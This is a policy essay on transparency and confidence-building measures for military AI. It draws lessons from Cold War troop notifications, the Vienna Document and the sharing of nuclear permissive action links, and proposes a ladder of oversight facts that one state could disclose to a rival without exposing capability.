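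Stockholm also restricted what armies could do. A state could not hold an exercise of more than 40,000 troops unless it had listed the exercise in the calendar it sent out the previous November, and exercises of more than 75,000 needed notice about two years ahead. Under these rules, a state that wanted to use a huge exercise as cover for a surprise attack would have had to announce the exercise long in advance.

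### Missiles, and yearly lists of forces

The 1971 agreement required notice of missile tests only if the missiles would fly beyond the launching country's territory toward the other side. In 1988 the Reagan and Gorbachev governments extended this to every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, with at least 24 hours' notice. Each side could watch the launch with its own sensors and compare it with the announcement, so a lie would have been pointless and quickly discovered. This is the Cold War measure closest to the example of the vessels that stop when they lose contact, because in both cases a state announces what a machine will do and its rival watches it do so.

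Even an accurate and timely notification can fail if the government that receives it doesn't pass it on to the people who need it. In January 1995 Norway notified Russia before launching a large research rocket, but the information did not reach the Russian radar crews. They thought the rocket might be a missile, and the alarm reached President Yeltsin. Similarly, a state achieves little by explaining its drones to a rival's foreign ministry if the captain of the frigate that encounters them is never told.

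In Europe, the Vienna Document of 1990 added a yearly exchange of information on armed forces. States listed their army units down to brigades or regiments, with their location, peacetime strength and main weapons, and other states could visit some of those units to check the list. Later editions lowered the threshold for announcing exercises. Since 1992 it has been 9,000 troops or 250 tanks, and the 2011 edition, which is still current, also counts armoured vehicles and artillery. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which has 57 member states and oversees the document, lists easier procedures for inspections, visits and contacts among the 2011 improvements.

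### Did the measures calm the rivalry, or did calm allow the measures?

For the troop measures, the order of events favours the second answer. NATO had proposed inspections in January 1984, and what changed by 1986 was the Soviet leadership. Gorbachev came to power in 1985 and met Reagan in Geneva that November, which the U.S. Department of State credits with giving the talks political impetus. The weaker Helsinki measures were in force throughout the early 1980s but did not prevent the tensions of those years.

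Still, the Stockholm inspections had some effect of their own. American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk in August 1987, and Soviet officers were soon inspecting NATO exercises in return. That December the two superpowers signed a treaty eliminating their medium-range missiles, with far more intrusive inspections. It would be hard to show that the Stockholm inspections made the treaty possible, because Gorbachev wanted both. But by then officials on each side had seen that they could admit the other's inspectors for two days and lose very little. This sequence is roughly the step-by-step exchange that Jervis recommended.

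The number of exercises that states reported is a poor measure of success. Armies shrank after the Cold War, so fewer exercises reached the reporting thresholds, and a low count might reflect restraint, lack of money or concealment. Nor can anyone count the wars prevented by observers' reassuring reports. The case that the measures worked is strongest at sea, where dangerous incidents were frequent and visible, the problem eased, and neither navy gained anything from a collision.

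### How to obey the rules and still hide an army

The rules for exercises had two gaps, both visible in the Stockholm text. The notification threshold applied to troops in a single exercise under a single operational command. A state could therefore divide a large exercise into several, with separate commanders on paper, and keep each below the threshold. Western governments suspected Russia of doing this in its Zapad exercise of 2017. Russia and Belarus declared 12,700 troops for it, 300 fewer than the number that would have required them to invite observers from every state.

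The other gap concerned exercises that a government orders without warning to test its troops' readiness. Announcing these 42 days ahead would have defeated their purpose, so the negotiators let the government give notice when the troops started to move, and required it to invite observers only if the exercise lasted more than 72 hours. The Vienna Document kept this exception. In February 2014 Russia ordered a snap exercise of about 150,000 troops while its forces were taking over Crimea. Because there may be good military reasons to test troops without warning, even an honest state would have wanted the exception, and this made it convenient for a state that meant to abuse it.

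The Vienna Document also lets a state worried about unusual military activity demand an explanation within 48 hours. *Russia Refuses Annual Vienna Document Data Exchange* (Hernández, 2023) reports that after Russia's first invasion in 2014, Ukraine invited other states to send unarmed personnel to examine its territory, but they could not get into Crimea. In 2021 Ukraine asked Russia about the troops gathering near its border, and Russia said it had no obligation to answer (Hernández, 2023). Russia did accept a Swiss inspection in the Voronezh and Belgorod regions, which gave the inspectors real access to an area near Ukraine but had no important effect.

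Contacts were also weakening. That February, senior Russian delegates stayed away from the OSCE's seminar on military doctrine for the first time, according to a headline in the Security and Human Rights Monitor's *2011 Vienna Document* collection.

In January 2022 Latvia asked to inspect a joint Russian and Belarusian exercise. Russia refused, citing Covid-19, and then stopped hosting inspections and visits altogether, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports. It launched its full invasion of Ukraine in February. Other governments already knew that Russia had massed an army, since commercial satellites had been photographing it for months. But they did not reliably know what President Putin would do with it, and the refusal was a clue. A state that was only exercising would have had more reason to let the Latvians in, though the pandemic gave it a plausible excuse not to.

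Russia formally stopped sharing data later, when it told the other states in a letter that it would not send its yearly report. European Pravda's *Russia refuses to disclose information about its armed forces to OSCE* (2023) dates the letter to 16 January 2023. In it, Russia complained that the Czech Republic had suspended its own obligations towards Russia, that Ukraine had announced it would not take part, and that 29 states had sent some notifications late or not at all. Nikolay Kobrinets, a Russian foreign ministry official, told TASS that Western countries were using verification to gather intelligence and that the information could reach Ukraine's forces.

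The complaint is self-serving, coming from the country that started the war, but it is not absurd. A list of brigades with their locations and weapons has different uses in peacetime and in war. Sergei Shoigu, then Russia's defence minister, had already said in August 2022 that verification without trust becomes a source of intelligence. Coe and Vaynman's upper limit on openness falls sharply once fighting starts, for the victim as well as the aggressor.

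According to Hernández, 50 of the 57 states had nonetheless reported on time for 2023, and four more, including Ukraine, reported late. This made Russia's failure to report stand out. Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan didn't report either, but they hadn't done so for years, and nobody took them to be planning an attack. A missing report can therefore cause alarm only if the state had been reporting regularly.

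Russia had resisted changes to the system well before this. Governments are supposed to update the document every five years, but Russia has prevented this since 2016 and in 2019 rejected a package proposed by Germany and 33 other states, according to the German Federal Foreign Office's *The Vienna Document on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (2025). Many other states continue to inspect and visit each other, but this gives them access mainly to countries they did not fear. In December 2026 Yulia Zhdanova, the head of Russia's delegation to the Vienna talks, questioned whether the OSCE should have any role in future arms control, according to *Russia Questions Whether OSCE Should Be Involved in Arms Control* (2026), a report by the Russian state media outlet Sputnik.

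### What carries over to AI

The procedures transfer fairly easily. A and B could agree on a form for notices, a deadline for answering questions and an officer to take calls, without settling what counts as AI. They could also copy the two navies' annual meetings, where people who knew the ships dealt with complaints before politicians took them up. Miotto (2025), in *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, sees most promise in this part of the European system, including its contact points for hazardous incidents. His example is a drone that strays into a neighbour's airspace after its navigation fails. A quick explanation could prevent the neighbour from treating it as an attack.

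Miotto also argues that a neighbour may care more about why a state has put an AI-equipped drone on the border than about how well its software works. That is true of a surveillance drone in peacetime, but less true of an armed vessel heading for a frigate, because the frigate's captain cares a great deal about whether the vessel's software works.

The Vienna Document's thresholds transfer badly to military AI. "13,000 troops or 300 tanks" was a useful rule because both sides could agree on what a tank was, see roughly how many had left their barracks and send four people to count them. If a rule required notice of any exercise with more than 50 autonomous vessels, B would have to work out which vessels were autonomous that day. A state could also evade this rule more easily than Russia evades the Vienna Document. Splitting an exercise at least requires separate commanders, while reclassifying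 a vessel as remotely controlled might take one line in a report. A software update also involves no movement of forces for A to announce.

Inspection has a similar problem. Miotto thinks states are unlikely to let rivals examine military AI software, partly because engineers are unsure how to test whether such systems behave as intended. The Stockholm inspectors succeeded without opening any vehicles because what they had come to check was visible from outside. To check whether a human must approve a shot, inspectors would have to examine the inside of the vehicle and the people who command it, both of which the negotiators of 1986 agreed to keep off limits.

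## Has a state shared safety technology with a rival without giving away the weapon?

In the early 1960s, the United States told the Soviet Union about the permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock inside its nuclear weapons that stops anyone from arming them without authorization. This is probably the closest precedent for disclosing how a state supervises its military AI, because a PAL controls who can use a bomb, and a rival can know about the lock without learning how to build the bomb.

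American politicians saw the need for such a lock around 1960, when members of a congressional committee toured NATO bases with Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. They found allied pilots ready to take off in aircraft loaded with American nuclear bombs. At one airfield, the only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When asked what he would do if the pilot decided to leave without orders, the sentry said he would shoot the pilot, and Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead.

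A permissive action link (PAL) interrupts the circuits that arm a nuclear weapon and completes them only when it receives the right code. Early models took a four-digit number. Some later ones disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts. Senior commanders control the release of the code, so a crew, an ally or a thief who has the weapon may be unable to set it off. According to the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), President Kennedy decided in June 1962 to buy the devices for all American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held them.

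### What Washington told Moscow

That December John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the locks in a speech at the University of Michigan and presented them as a form of arms restraint that a country could practise without a treaty. The US government wanted Soviet leaders to hear this because a missile fired by a rogue Soviet officer would kill as many Americans as an authorised launch.

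It is less clear what Americans told the Soviets privately. American scientists seem to have brought up the locks, called permissive action links (PALs), with Soviet colleagues at unofficial arms control meetings such as the Pugwash conferences. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, write that the United States shared basic designs in the early 1960s, and that early PALs were simple enough to explain without compromising sensitive weapons information. Other accounts date the first offer of design details to 1971 and add that the Soviets were not interested. These accounts could all be true if the United States shared little more than the principle in the 1960s and offered the design details later.

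Washington withheld the codes and the details of where the lock sat in the warhead and how it resisted tampering. The design details became more important as the locks improved. Engineers had attached the first PALs to the weapon's wiring, where a competent technician might have bypassed them. They later put the lock deep inside the warhead and gave some weapons a protective skin that wrecks the weapon if anyone cuts through it. A full description of such a lock would also reveal a good deal about the warhead.

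Moscow's response is hard to establish. Thomas Reed, a former US Air Force secretary, wrote that the Soviets never had PALs and relied on watchers who were themselves watched. A former Soviet general implied that technical controls existed at some point, and Western specialists generally believe that Soviet missiles had electronic locks later in the Cold War. Even if they did, Soviet engineers may have come up with the idea independently.

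The Soviets could copy the idea without trusting American claims, because their engineers could build and test a coded lock themselves. The disclosure was weaker as reassurance about American weapons, because the Soviets had no way of finding out whether the speech described the whole arsenal. McNaughton spoke only six months after Kennedy's decision, when few weapons had the locks. More than a decade later, when Greece and Turkey clashed over Cyprus in 1974, the US defence secretary learned that many tactical nuclear weapons still had none. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, later said that the air force had set the similar locks in its missile silos to eight zeros, which the air force denied.

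### China and Pakistan

By the 1990s the United States had better locks for its nuclear weapons, known as permissive action links (PALs), and was less willing to discuss them with China. American and Chinese weapons laboratories had begun to exchange visits, and Chinese specialists reportedly asked about PALs. The Clinton administration refused to share the technology because officials feared that it would improve Chinese warheads and reveal how American ones worked. The exchanges collapsed at the end of the decade, when a congressional committee accused China of stealing warhead designs, an accusation China denied.

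The U.S.-China nuclear relationship was also lopsided. Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, writes in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) that China was a latecomer in nuclear science, power, safety and security and was eager to learn, while the United States led in all four. A state that expects to learn little in return can justify the risk of sharing only by the accidents it might prevent in the other country.

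The problem was more urgent in Pakistan. After the attacks of September 2001, the Bush administration feared that terrorists might obtain a Pakistani weapon, and it considered sharing PALs. The Non-Proliferation Treaty was an obstacle because it forbids the recognised nuclear powers to help other states acquire nuclear weapons, and Pakistan counts as one of those other states because it had not tested a weapon before 1967. Pakistani officials also objected that an American lock might contain a hidden switch that let Washington disable their weapons. American technicians fitting the locks would also have learned where the warheads were.

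The United States and Pakistan settled for more limited cooperation. Within limits set by US law and Pakistani sensitivities, Washington provided about $100 million in training and equipment after 2001, or about one per cent of its aid to Pakistan in those years, according to *Managing the Danger from Pakistan's Nuclear Stockpile*. Fences, detectors and guard training protect a warhead without anyone having to open it. Pakistani officials have since said that their country's weapons have code locks designed in Pakistan.

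Governments can get round some of these barriers when they want to. In the 1970s American scientists helped France with its warheads through "negative guidance", in which French scientists described their plans and the Americans indicated whether they were on the right track. But France was an ally, and a rival would have to be much more trusting to reveal its plans in return for this kind of help.

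### Ideas and know-how

*Keep your enemies safer* (2024), by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, examines why the United States helped in some of these cases and not in others. It compares American dealings with the Soviet Union, Russia, China and Pakistan, and traces how officials and scientists decided what to share. Political motive alone is a poor explanation for the difference, because the United States had good reason to want safer weapons in all four countries.

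Ding argues that much depends on how complex the technology is. A government can share the idea behind a simple device in a speech or conversation and let the recipient work out the rest. A complex device involves tacit knowledge, the know-how that engineers pick up by working together and cannot fully write down. To convey it, specialists from both countries have to meet repeatedly and discuss real equipment, and each side risks giving away secrets. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of comparisons between nuclear weapons and AI, identifies technological complexity and mutual trust as the two key factors in Ding's study.

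| Case | What the other side stood to learn | Contact between weapons experts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1960s | That a coded lock in a weapon was possible | Very little | Washington shared the idea |
| China, 1990s | How modern locks fit into a warhead | Recent, and soon broken off | Washington refused |
| Russia, 1990s | How to protect warheads and nuclear material in practice | Frequent laboratory visits | Both sides shared some technical information |
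| Pakistan, after 2001 | How to fit a lock to its own warheads | Very little | Washington gave training and equipment, not locks |

Russia is the most useful comparison. The technology was complex there too, and Russia, until recently an enemy, still had thousands of warheads aimed at the United States. But American and Russian scientists had started to get to know each other. In 1988 American and Soviet teams measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites in the Joint Verification Experiment, and from 1992 the two countries' weapons laboratories worked together directly. In 1994 the two governments signed an agreement to exchange technical information on warhead safety and security.

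*How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND, draws a slightly different lesson. It attributes the success with the Soviet Union to prior engagement between experts, and the failures with China and Pakistan to the lack of it. This explanation fits Russia in the 1990s better than the Soviet Union in 1962, when weapons scientists on the two sides hardly knew each other. Ding's account, unlike RAND's, explains why sharing could succeed without those relationships.

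The United States was the potential supplier in all four cases, and they differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of complexity. Washington refused China an advanced lock when suspicion about espionage was growing, and Pakistan faced a treaty obstacle that the Soviet Union never did. Russia was also poor and disorganised after 1991, so Washington was unusually afraid that Russian weapons would go missing, and Moscow was unusually willing to accept help. Still, the history of the device gives some support to the explanation, because the device became harder to share as engineers built it further into the weapon.

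The United States and China now have little of the contact that Ding considers necessary for sharing complex technology. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes a programme that Stanford University ran with Chinese nuclear experts from 2014 to 2020 on security against nuclear and radiological terrorism. The two countries could discuss this threat without discussing each other's arsenals. In July 2026 experts from both countries met at a nuclear security centre outside Beijing that their governments had opened together ten years earlier. NTI (2026), the American non-profit that helped to host the meeting, reports that strategic competition has derailed official engagement on nuclear security.

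### Would a safer weapon be used more?

American officials also refused Pakistan because, according to RAND, they feared that better control over launch would encourage it to keep its weapons at higher readiness and so increase the overall risk. In 2007 Pakistan reportedly stored its warheads unassembled, with the fissile core apart from the explosives and both apart from the missiles and aircraft (Kerr and Nikitin, 2007, *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons*). Separate storage is a crude but good safeguard, and a government with reliable locks on its weapons might feel able to give it up.

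The American armed forces had reasoned in much the same way. They resisted PALs for years, then accepted them partly because the locks let them scatter their weapons widely in a crisis without losing control of their use. Scattered weapons would be harder for an enemy to destroy.

If a state deploys n weapons and each has a probability p of causing an accident, it should expect about np accidents. A safety device that removes a share r of the risk reduces this to n(1 − r)p if n stays the same. The objection holds if the state multiplies its deployments by more than 1/(1 − r), because accidents then increase despite the device. That limit is a doubling for a device that halves the risk and a tenfold increase, which few navies could afford, for one that removes 90% of it. The worry is therefore greatest about aid that makes an unreliable weapon only somewhat more reliable.

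RAND applies the same worry to AI, arguing that "seatbelts and brakes" could help Chinese organisations "drive faster and more dangerously". Its concern is that a government would use marginally safer but still unreliable military systems in a crisis, when it would otherwise have held them back. The objection applies more to helping a rival than to telling it about one's own precautions. If A says that an officer must approve every shot its vessels fire, this doesn't make B's vessels safer or give B a new reason to send out more of them. But B might well copy a dependable shutdown if A explained how to build one, and then sail closer to A's frigates.

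### Which parts of AI oversight resemble a lock?

Suppose A puts a switch between the computer and the gun on its vessel, and the switch closes only when an officer ashore sends a code. The switch works the same way however good or bad the software is, and A could explain it to B in a page without mentioning the gun's range or how the computer picks targets. By Ding's reasoning, a government can share this kind of thing as an idea. Some of the procedures around it, such as having two officers agree before either sends the code, are even easier to describe.

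Even here the comparison is limited, because a PAL prevents unauthorised use but not mistaken use by an authorised officer. If the vessel's software labels a fishing boat as a missile craft and the officer believes it, the code is sent and the lock opens as designed. Many of the worries about military AI concern this kind of mistake.

A remote lock also depends on communications. The US Navy long left PALs off its submarine weapons, partly because it could not be sure of reaching a submerged boat. It relied instead on procedures that required most of the crew to take part in a launch. An uncrewed submarine can't use such procedures, so A would have to choose between a lock that jamming could keep shut and one whose code is stored on the vessel, which would provide little protection.

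Other safeguards also make the system more effective. A vessel that can tell a trawler from a warship in bad weather is less likely to sink the trawler and more likely to hit the warship. A cannot share the method that protects trawlers without also helping B hit warships. RAND gives examples from civilian AI. Developers use human ratings to make a model follow instructions, and the same technique can make it follow anyone's instructions. A test of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks can also help train a model to do so. Research into how models work internally is mostly done for safety, but in a few cases it has led to more efficient designs.

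By contrast, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence: Workshop Proceedings* (2023) treats safety and performance as separate areas of research, so that states could cooperate on safety while restricting work on performance. It also points out that commercial laboratories often publish their safety work. This separation is reasonable for some work, including methods for tracing where content came from, but it is less convincing for a weapon whose safety depends on recognising its target.

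Bucknall and colleagues list four ways cooperation could do harm. It could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival in particular, expose secrets, or let someone plant a back door in a joint project. They conclude that research on verification and shared protocols may suit rivals best. RAND also prefers risk-management procedures and incident reporting to technical work, and noted in January 2025 that all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of incident reporting. On incident reporting, at least, American officials could learn something from China, which was rarely true of nuclear safety in the 1990s.

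The closest proposal to a PAL for AI is *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which suggests adding a mechanism to AI chips that could check and enforce compliance with an agreed rule without revealing the owner's secrets. To be useful between great powers, the mechanism would need an enclosure that even a determined state could not tamper with, like the protective skin on a later PAL. The proposal is mainly about the development of powerful AI rather than weapons, but a chip in a weapon could in principle enforce a rule about who must approve a shot.

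Such a chip would raise the same fear of a hidden switch that Pakistan had. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the American chip company Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in chips made for the Chinese market, and Nvidia denied there were any. A government that suspects commercial chips is unlikely to put a rival's lock in its warships. It might build its own lock from a published design, as the Soviets could have done with the PAL, but then the rival would have to trust that it had installed the lock.

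## Which facts about oversight can be shared without exposing capability?

Most of the arrangements that keep a military AI system under human authority are harder to disclose safely than a coded lock. A state can rank the facts about them from least to most revealing, disclose them in that order, and stop when the next disclosure would do more harm than good.

### Transparent to whom?

Governments often promise "transparency" about military AI without meaning that a rival will learn anything. *Through a Glass, Darkly* (Marijan, 2025) distinguishes internal transparency, which lets a military's own people understand a system, from external transparency towards other states and the public. The American directive on autonomous weapons, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), asks for technology that is "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel",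 a group that does not include a rival's officers.

Even for the operator, transparency has two meanings. The US National Academies, which Marijan cites, distinguish display transparency, which shows operators what a system is doing at the moment, from explainability, which lets someone work out afterwards why it did it. An officer with seconds to decide needs display transparency, while an accident investigator needs explainability. Marijan also reports Nathan Gabriel Wood's argument that soldiers need to predict when a system will work and when it won't, more than they need to explain it. Similarly, the captain of B's frigate could use a reliable account of what A's vessel will do next, but an explanation of A's software would be useless on the bridge.

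Transparency between states usually means handing over information. In 2015 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) proposed that governments exchange their standards and procedures for deploying weapons, and the degree and type of human control in various systems. They could do this publicly or privately. If A publishes the information, all its other adversaries can read it as well as B. CNAS sees advantages in private military talks, where officials can aim a message at one audience and feel less pressure to look strong. A might therefore tell B things it would never publish, but outsiders would then be unable to spot false claims.

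### The ladder

| What A discloses | What B learns about control | What B could infer about capability | Who bears the cost of release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Published policy | A's rules, and the exceptions to them | Little beyond the kinds of weapon A expects to own | Ministers, whom critics can hold to the text |
| 2. Offices that approve and review | Who has to say yes, and how senior they are | Almost nothing | The named officials, who become answerable |
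| 3. Method of legal review | Which questions the lawyers ask, and what triggers a new review | Roughly which kinds of weapon are coming | The lawyers, whose method others can attack |
| 4. Standards for testing and training | Which failures A looks for, and how crews qualify | Which conditions A finds difficult | The whole force, if B's weapons improve as a result |
| 5. Limits on time, area and target type | Where and when B might meet the system, and what it may attack | Endurance, reach and weak spots | Crews at sea |
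| 6. Shutdown and fallback | Whether a person can stop the system, and what it does when something fails | What the system depends on | Crews at sea, above all in a war |
| 7. Accident reports | Whether A finds faults and corrects them | Faults that may still be there | Commanders, ministers and the manufacturer |
| 8. Test results | How often the controls work | Performance in the tested conditions | The force and the manufacturer |
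| 9. Software or a live system | How one version really behaves | Nearly everything | The force, the manufacturer and any ally with the same system |

The order is approximate. A report on a steering fault in harbour may reveal less than an exact mission boundary. A state can also disclose that a shutdown mechanism exists long before explaining how it works.

The last column helps predict which facts governments will withhold for the wrong reasons. If A reveals a fallback, sailors may be harmed, while the ministers who approved the release lose nothing directly. An accident report embarrasses the ministers themselves, so governments will probably keep these reports more secret than security requires.

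### Policy, offices and lawyers

B can learn more from the exceptions in a published policy than from its principles, because a rival that read only the general rule would think the oversight stricter than it is. The American directive requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three to approve it again before the forces field it. But it exempts several groups of weapons, including systems that defend a crewed ship against sudden attack under an operator's supervision, and the deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

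Changes between editions of the directive are also informative. Scharre (2023), a CNAS researcher who annotated the new text, noticed that the 2012 edition limited how long an engagement could last and that the 2023 edition added a limit on area. In the same passage, the drafters replaced "ensure" with "provide sufficient confidence", which he considers a softer requirement. B might read the new wording as a loosening of control, or as honesty about how much testing can prove. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) reports that the White House told the Pentagon in 2026 to review and update the directive within 90 days, which would give foreign readers another edition to compare.

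Naming the offices that approve a weapon reveals almost nothing about the weapon, but it doesn't show that the offices do much. Human Rights Watch (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019, seven years after the American review process began, that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. Perhaps the armed forces had built nothing that needed review, or perhaps the exemptions were too wide. A state could settle the question by publishing the number of reviews, refusals and waivers each year. Those numbers would give a rival a rough idea of how many new weapons are being developed, so the state might prefer to write "fewer than five" instead of an exact figure.

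A government can disclose how it conducts legal reviews of weapons without disclosing the resulting opinions. The method is a list of questions, such as whether crews can direct the weapon at a particular military target, and under what conditions. Each opinion uses test data to answer those questions for one weapon, which is a good reason to keep the opinion secret. SIPRI's *Implementing Article 36 weapon reviews in the light of increasing autonomy* argues for more cooperation and information-sharing between states on these reviews.

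The most useful harmless fact on the lower rungs may be what triggers a new review, because descriptions of software-driven weapons quickly go out of date. The American directive requires a new senior review when a weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those already approved, but it does not define how much change is substantial. A could improve on this by naming a few changes that always require a new review, such as any addition to the list of targets.

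### Tests, limits and shutdown

CNAS proposed that countries publish how they test military AI without giving technical details of particular systems. It suggests sharing only a high-level account of the process, because better testing could also make an adversary's weapons more effective. It doesn't settle whether a rival is more dangerous with reliable AI weapons or unreliable ones, which surely depends on the weapon. A should want B to test its early-warning system very well, for example, because the system might otherwise report an attack that isn't happening.

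The US Department of Defense requires testers to check that later changes to a weapon's software have not degraded its critical safety features. If a state told a rival that it had a similar rule, the rival would learn nothing about how well the state's weapons perform, but would know that the state had at least considered that an overnight update could make a weapon less safe.

Disclosing limits on time, area and targets exposes much more about capability than disclosing the earlier facts on the ladder, but these limits are also the first facts that a captain at sea could use directly. CNAS discusses agreements to keep autonomous systems out of certain areas but sees a political obstacle. The areas where an incident is most dangerous are often ones that both countries claim, and staying out may look like giving up the claim.

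A fallback is what a system does by itself when something goes wrong, whereas in a shutdown a person stops it. Under the American directive, a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the intended time and area must end it or get further input from its operator. A foreign reader can learn from this rule that a fallback exists, but not which weapons end the engagement and which seek input, or how they recognise the problem.

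### Accidents, test scores and code

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which carried Aegis, then the most sophisticated air-defence system at sea, shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed 290 people. The 2023 workshop proceedings on CBMs for AI (Shoker et al.) report that Aegis first identified the airliner as a military aircraft and later as civilian, but that the operators kept to the first identification. The commander of a second American ship had correctly judged the aircraft to be civilian, but he said nothing to the *Vincennes* because he trusted its technology more than his own judgement.

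The Pentagon published a censored version of its investigation within weeks. It found that Aegis had worked as designed and that the crew had misread the information on their screens. This differs from the account in the proceedings. Foreign navies could learn a good deal from the report about how supervision fails under pressure, and much less about the radar. But a state can describe its machines accurately and still omit the fact that matters most to the other side. The report left out that the ship had been in Iranian territorial waters, which Admiral William Crowe, America's top military officer at the time of the encounter, acknowledged on television only in 1992.

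Some accidents are easier to discuss because they don't involve weapons. In 2017 the American destroyer *John S. McCain* collided with another ship off Singapore, and ten sailors died. New touchscreen controls and the crew's confusion about their settings contributed to the collision. The American transport safety agency published a report in 2019. It concerned the ship's steering, and any navy with similar screens could learn from it.

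The workshop participants could not settle what would count as an incident, why anyone would join a scheme for sharing incident reports, or how to make sure the reports were accurate. Other industries protect those who report by hiding the names of those involved or giving the data to a trusted third party. Hiding names doesn't work between two navies, because each knows which accidents were its own and can tell that the rest happened to the other.

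Shoker and colleagues suggest sharing test results through system cards, documents in which a developer sets out a system's intended uses, its limitations and what testers found when they tried to make it fail. Readers don't need access to the system, so they can't copy it, but they also can't easily confirm the results, and rivals may have reasons to exaggerate or understate what their systems can do. The proceedings recommend that cards for defence systems also cover how operators might come to rely on the machine too much. Such over-reliance is close to what went wrong in 1988, and A could describe the risk without giving any performance figures.

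Access to the software or to a live system would tell B the most, and it is the least likely disclosure between rivals. Marijan warns that openness about how a system functions could help an adversary corrupt its data or interfere with it. The inspection would also be out of date after the next update, while the secrets B had learned might stay useful for years. Inspection would need what Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, calls "filterability". The inspected state must be able to separate proof of compliance from everything else, and confirm what the inspectors collected and kept. Daley is writing about monitoring the computers that train AI, and says it is still conjecture whether filtering would work there against a hostile state. Filtering seems even harder for a weapon in service.

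### Where control gives capability away

Sometimes a fact about oversight is also a fact about performance. Suppose A says that an officer always has at least *t* seconds to decide whether to shoot at an incoming missile flying at speed *v*. The ship must then detect the missile at a distance *d* of at least

*d* = *vt*,

even before counting the time the ship's own weapon needs to reach it. For a missile flying at 300 metres a second, a promise of 10 seconds means detection at 3 kilometres or more, which tells B nothing, since any warship's radar can do that. A promise of two minutes means at least 36 kilometres. Because of the Earth's curvature, a ship's own radar usually picks up a missile flying just above the waves at less than 30 kilometres. B would conclude that an aircraft or another ship was supplying the warning.

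Disclosing a longer time for human review reveals more about a state's sensors, but it is also more reassuring to a rival. Two minutes gives an operator time to question the machine's recommendation, while ten seconds may be only enough to press a button. If the state discloses the shorter time to protect its sensors, its rival may suspect that human approval is a formality.

Limits on where a system may operate can also reveal capability. If A keeps its drone vessels out of crowded straits, B may infer that their software handles traffic poorly. A could make that inference less certain by publishing a single list of waters excluded for legal, political or technical reasons, without saying which reason applied to each. B would know where to expect the vessels but would be less sure why they avoided other waters.

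Fallbacks create the most serious conflict between disclosure and secrecy. A reliable safeguard can be more dangerous to disclose than an unreliable one, as with A's vessels that stop when they lose contact. A could describe only how its systems behave in peacetime and say openly that wartime settings differ. This would cover most encounters between patrols, but B could not rely on the description in a crisis because it would not know which settings A was using.

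Disclosing a limit on how a weapon is used can reveal what the weapon is able to do. According to Just Security, some American weapons can operate fully autonomously but are fielded as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. Its example is the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, although in practice an operator decides whether it attacks. If A discloses such a rule, B learns that a person is in charge today and that A could change this with an order. B's military planners would probably prepare for the capability and ignore the rule.

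Facts that are harmless separately can be revealing when combined. Coe and Vaynman made this point about voluntary reports, and Daley adds that better AI makes the problem worse. A rival can combine compliance records with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific papers, then keep the records and analyse them again with later systems. A navy that sent B a new form after every software update would at least reveal how often it updates its software. It would be safer to send the form on a fixed date each year, with extra notices only for changes B's crews need to know about.

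### A disclosure form for a warship

In this hypothetical example, A's destroyers carry Palisade, a defensive system that protects them with radar, AI software and short-range missiles. Every figure below is invented. A sends this form to B's navy, which passes it on to its captains and pilots.

| Line | What A writes | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Shoots down missiles and drones attacking the ship | Released | B can see the launchers |
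| Approving office | The naval weapons board | Released | The name reveals nothing about performance |
| Legal review | Completed, and repeated after any change to the permitted targets | Released | The opinion itself stays secret because it uses test data |
| Modes | In approval mode, an officer approves each shot. In supervised mode, the system fires by itself and an officer can stop it | Released | B's pilots need to know that both exist |
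| Who chooses the mode | The captain, or an officer the captain has named | Released | It identifies a role, not a person or a place |
| Mode in use today | Blank | Withheld | It would show how ready the ship is to fight |
| Targets in supervised mode | Missiles and drones, never crewed aircraft or ships | Released | It protects B's crews |
| Area | Nothing more than 30 km from the ship | Range | The exact limit is the weapon's reach |
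| Length of supervised mode | Under two hours, unless the captain renews it | Range | The exact figure might show how long the crew can keep it up |
| Time to decide in approval mode | Usually at least 10 seconds | Range | The exact figure would help B estimate detection distance |
| Shutdown | An officer can stop the firing at any time | Released | The location and design of the control stay secret |
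| Response to a fault | A tested response exists | Details withheld | A known response invites interference |
| Conditions tested | Civilian air traffic, bad weather, several attackers at once | Released | Any competent navy would test these |
| Test scores | Blank | Withheld | They measure performance |
| Training | Watch officers requalify every year | Released | It shows effort without showing skill |
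| Accidents | A duty desk answers at all hours, and A reports any unintended firing within 72 hours | Released | Both sides gain from an early call |

The ranges have to be true and wide. If Palisade's real reach is 12 km, "nothing more than 30 km" is an honest promise that a pilot can use, and it fits so many possible weapons that B learns little about this one. B would learn far more from "between 10 and 15 km", which is equally honest. A should also keep the figure unchanged when it upgrades the missile, as long as the figure remains true, because a change from 30 to 40 km would reveal the upgrade.

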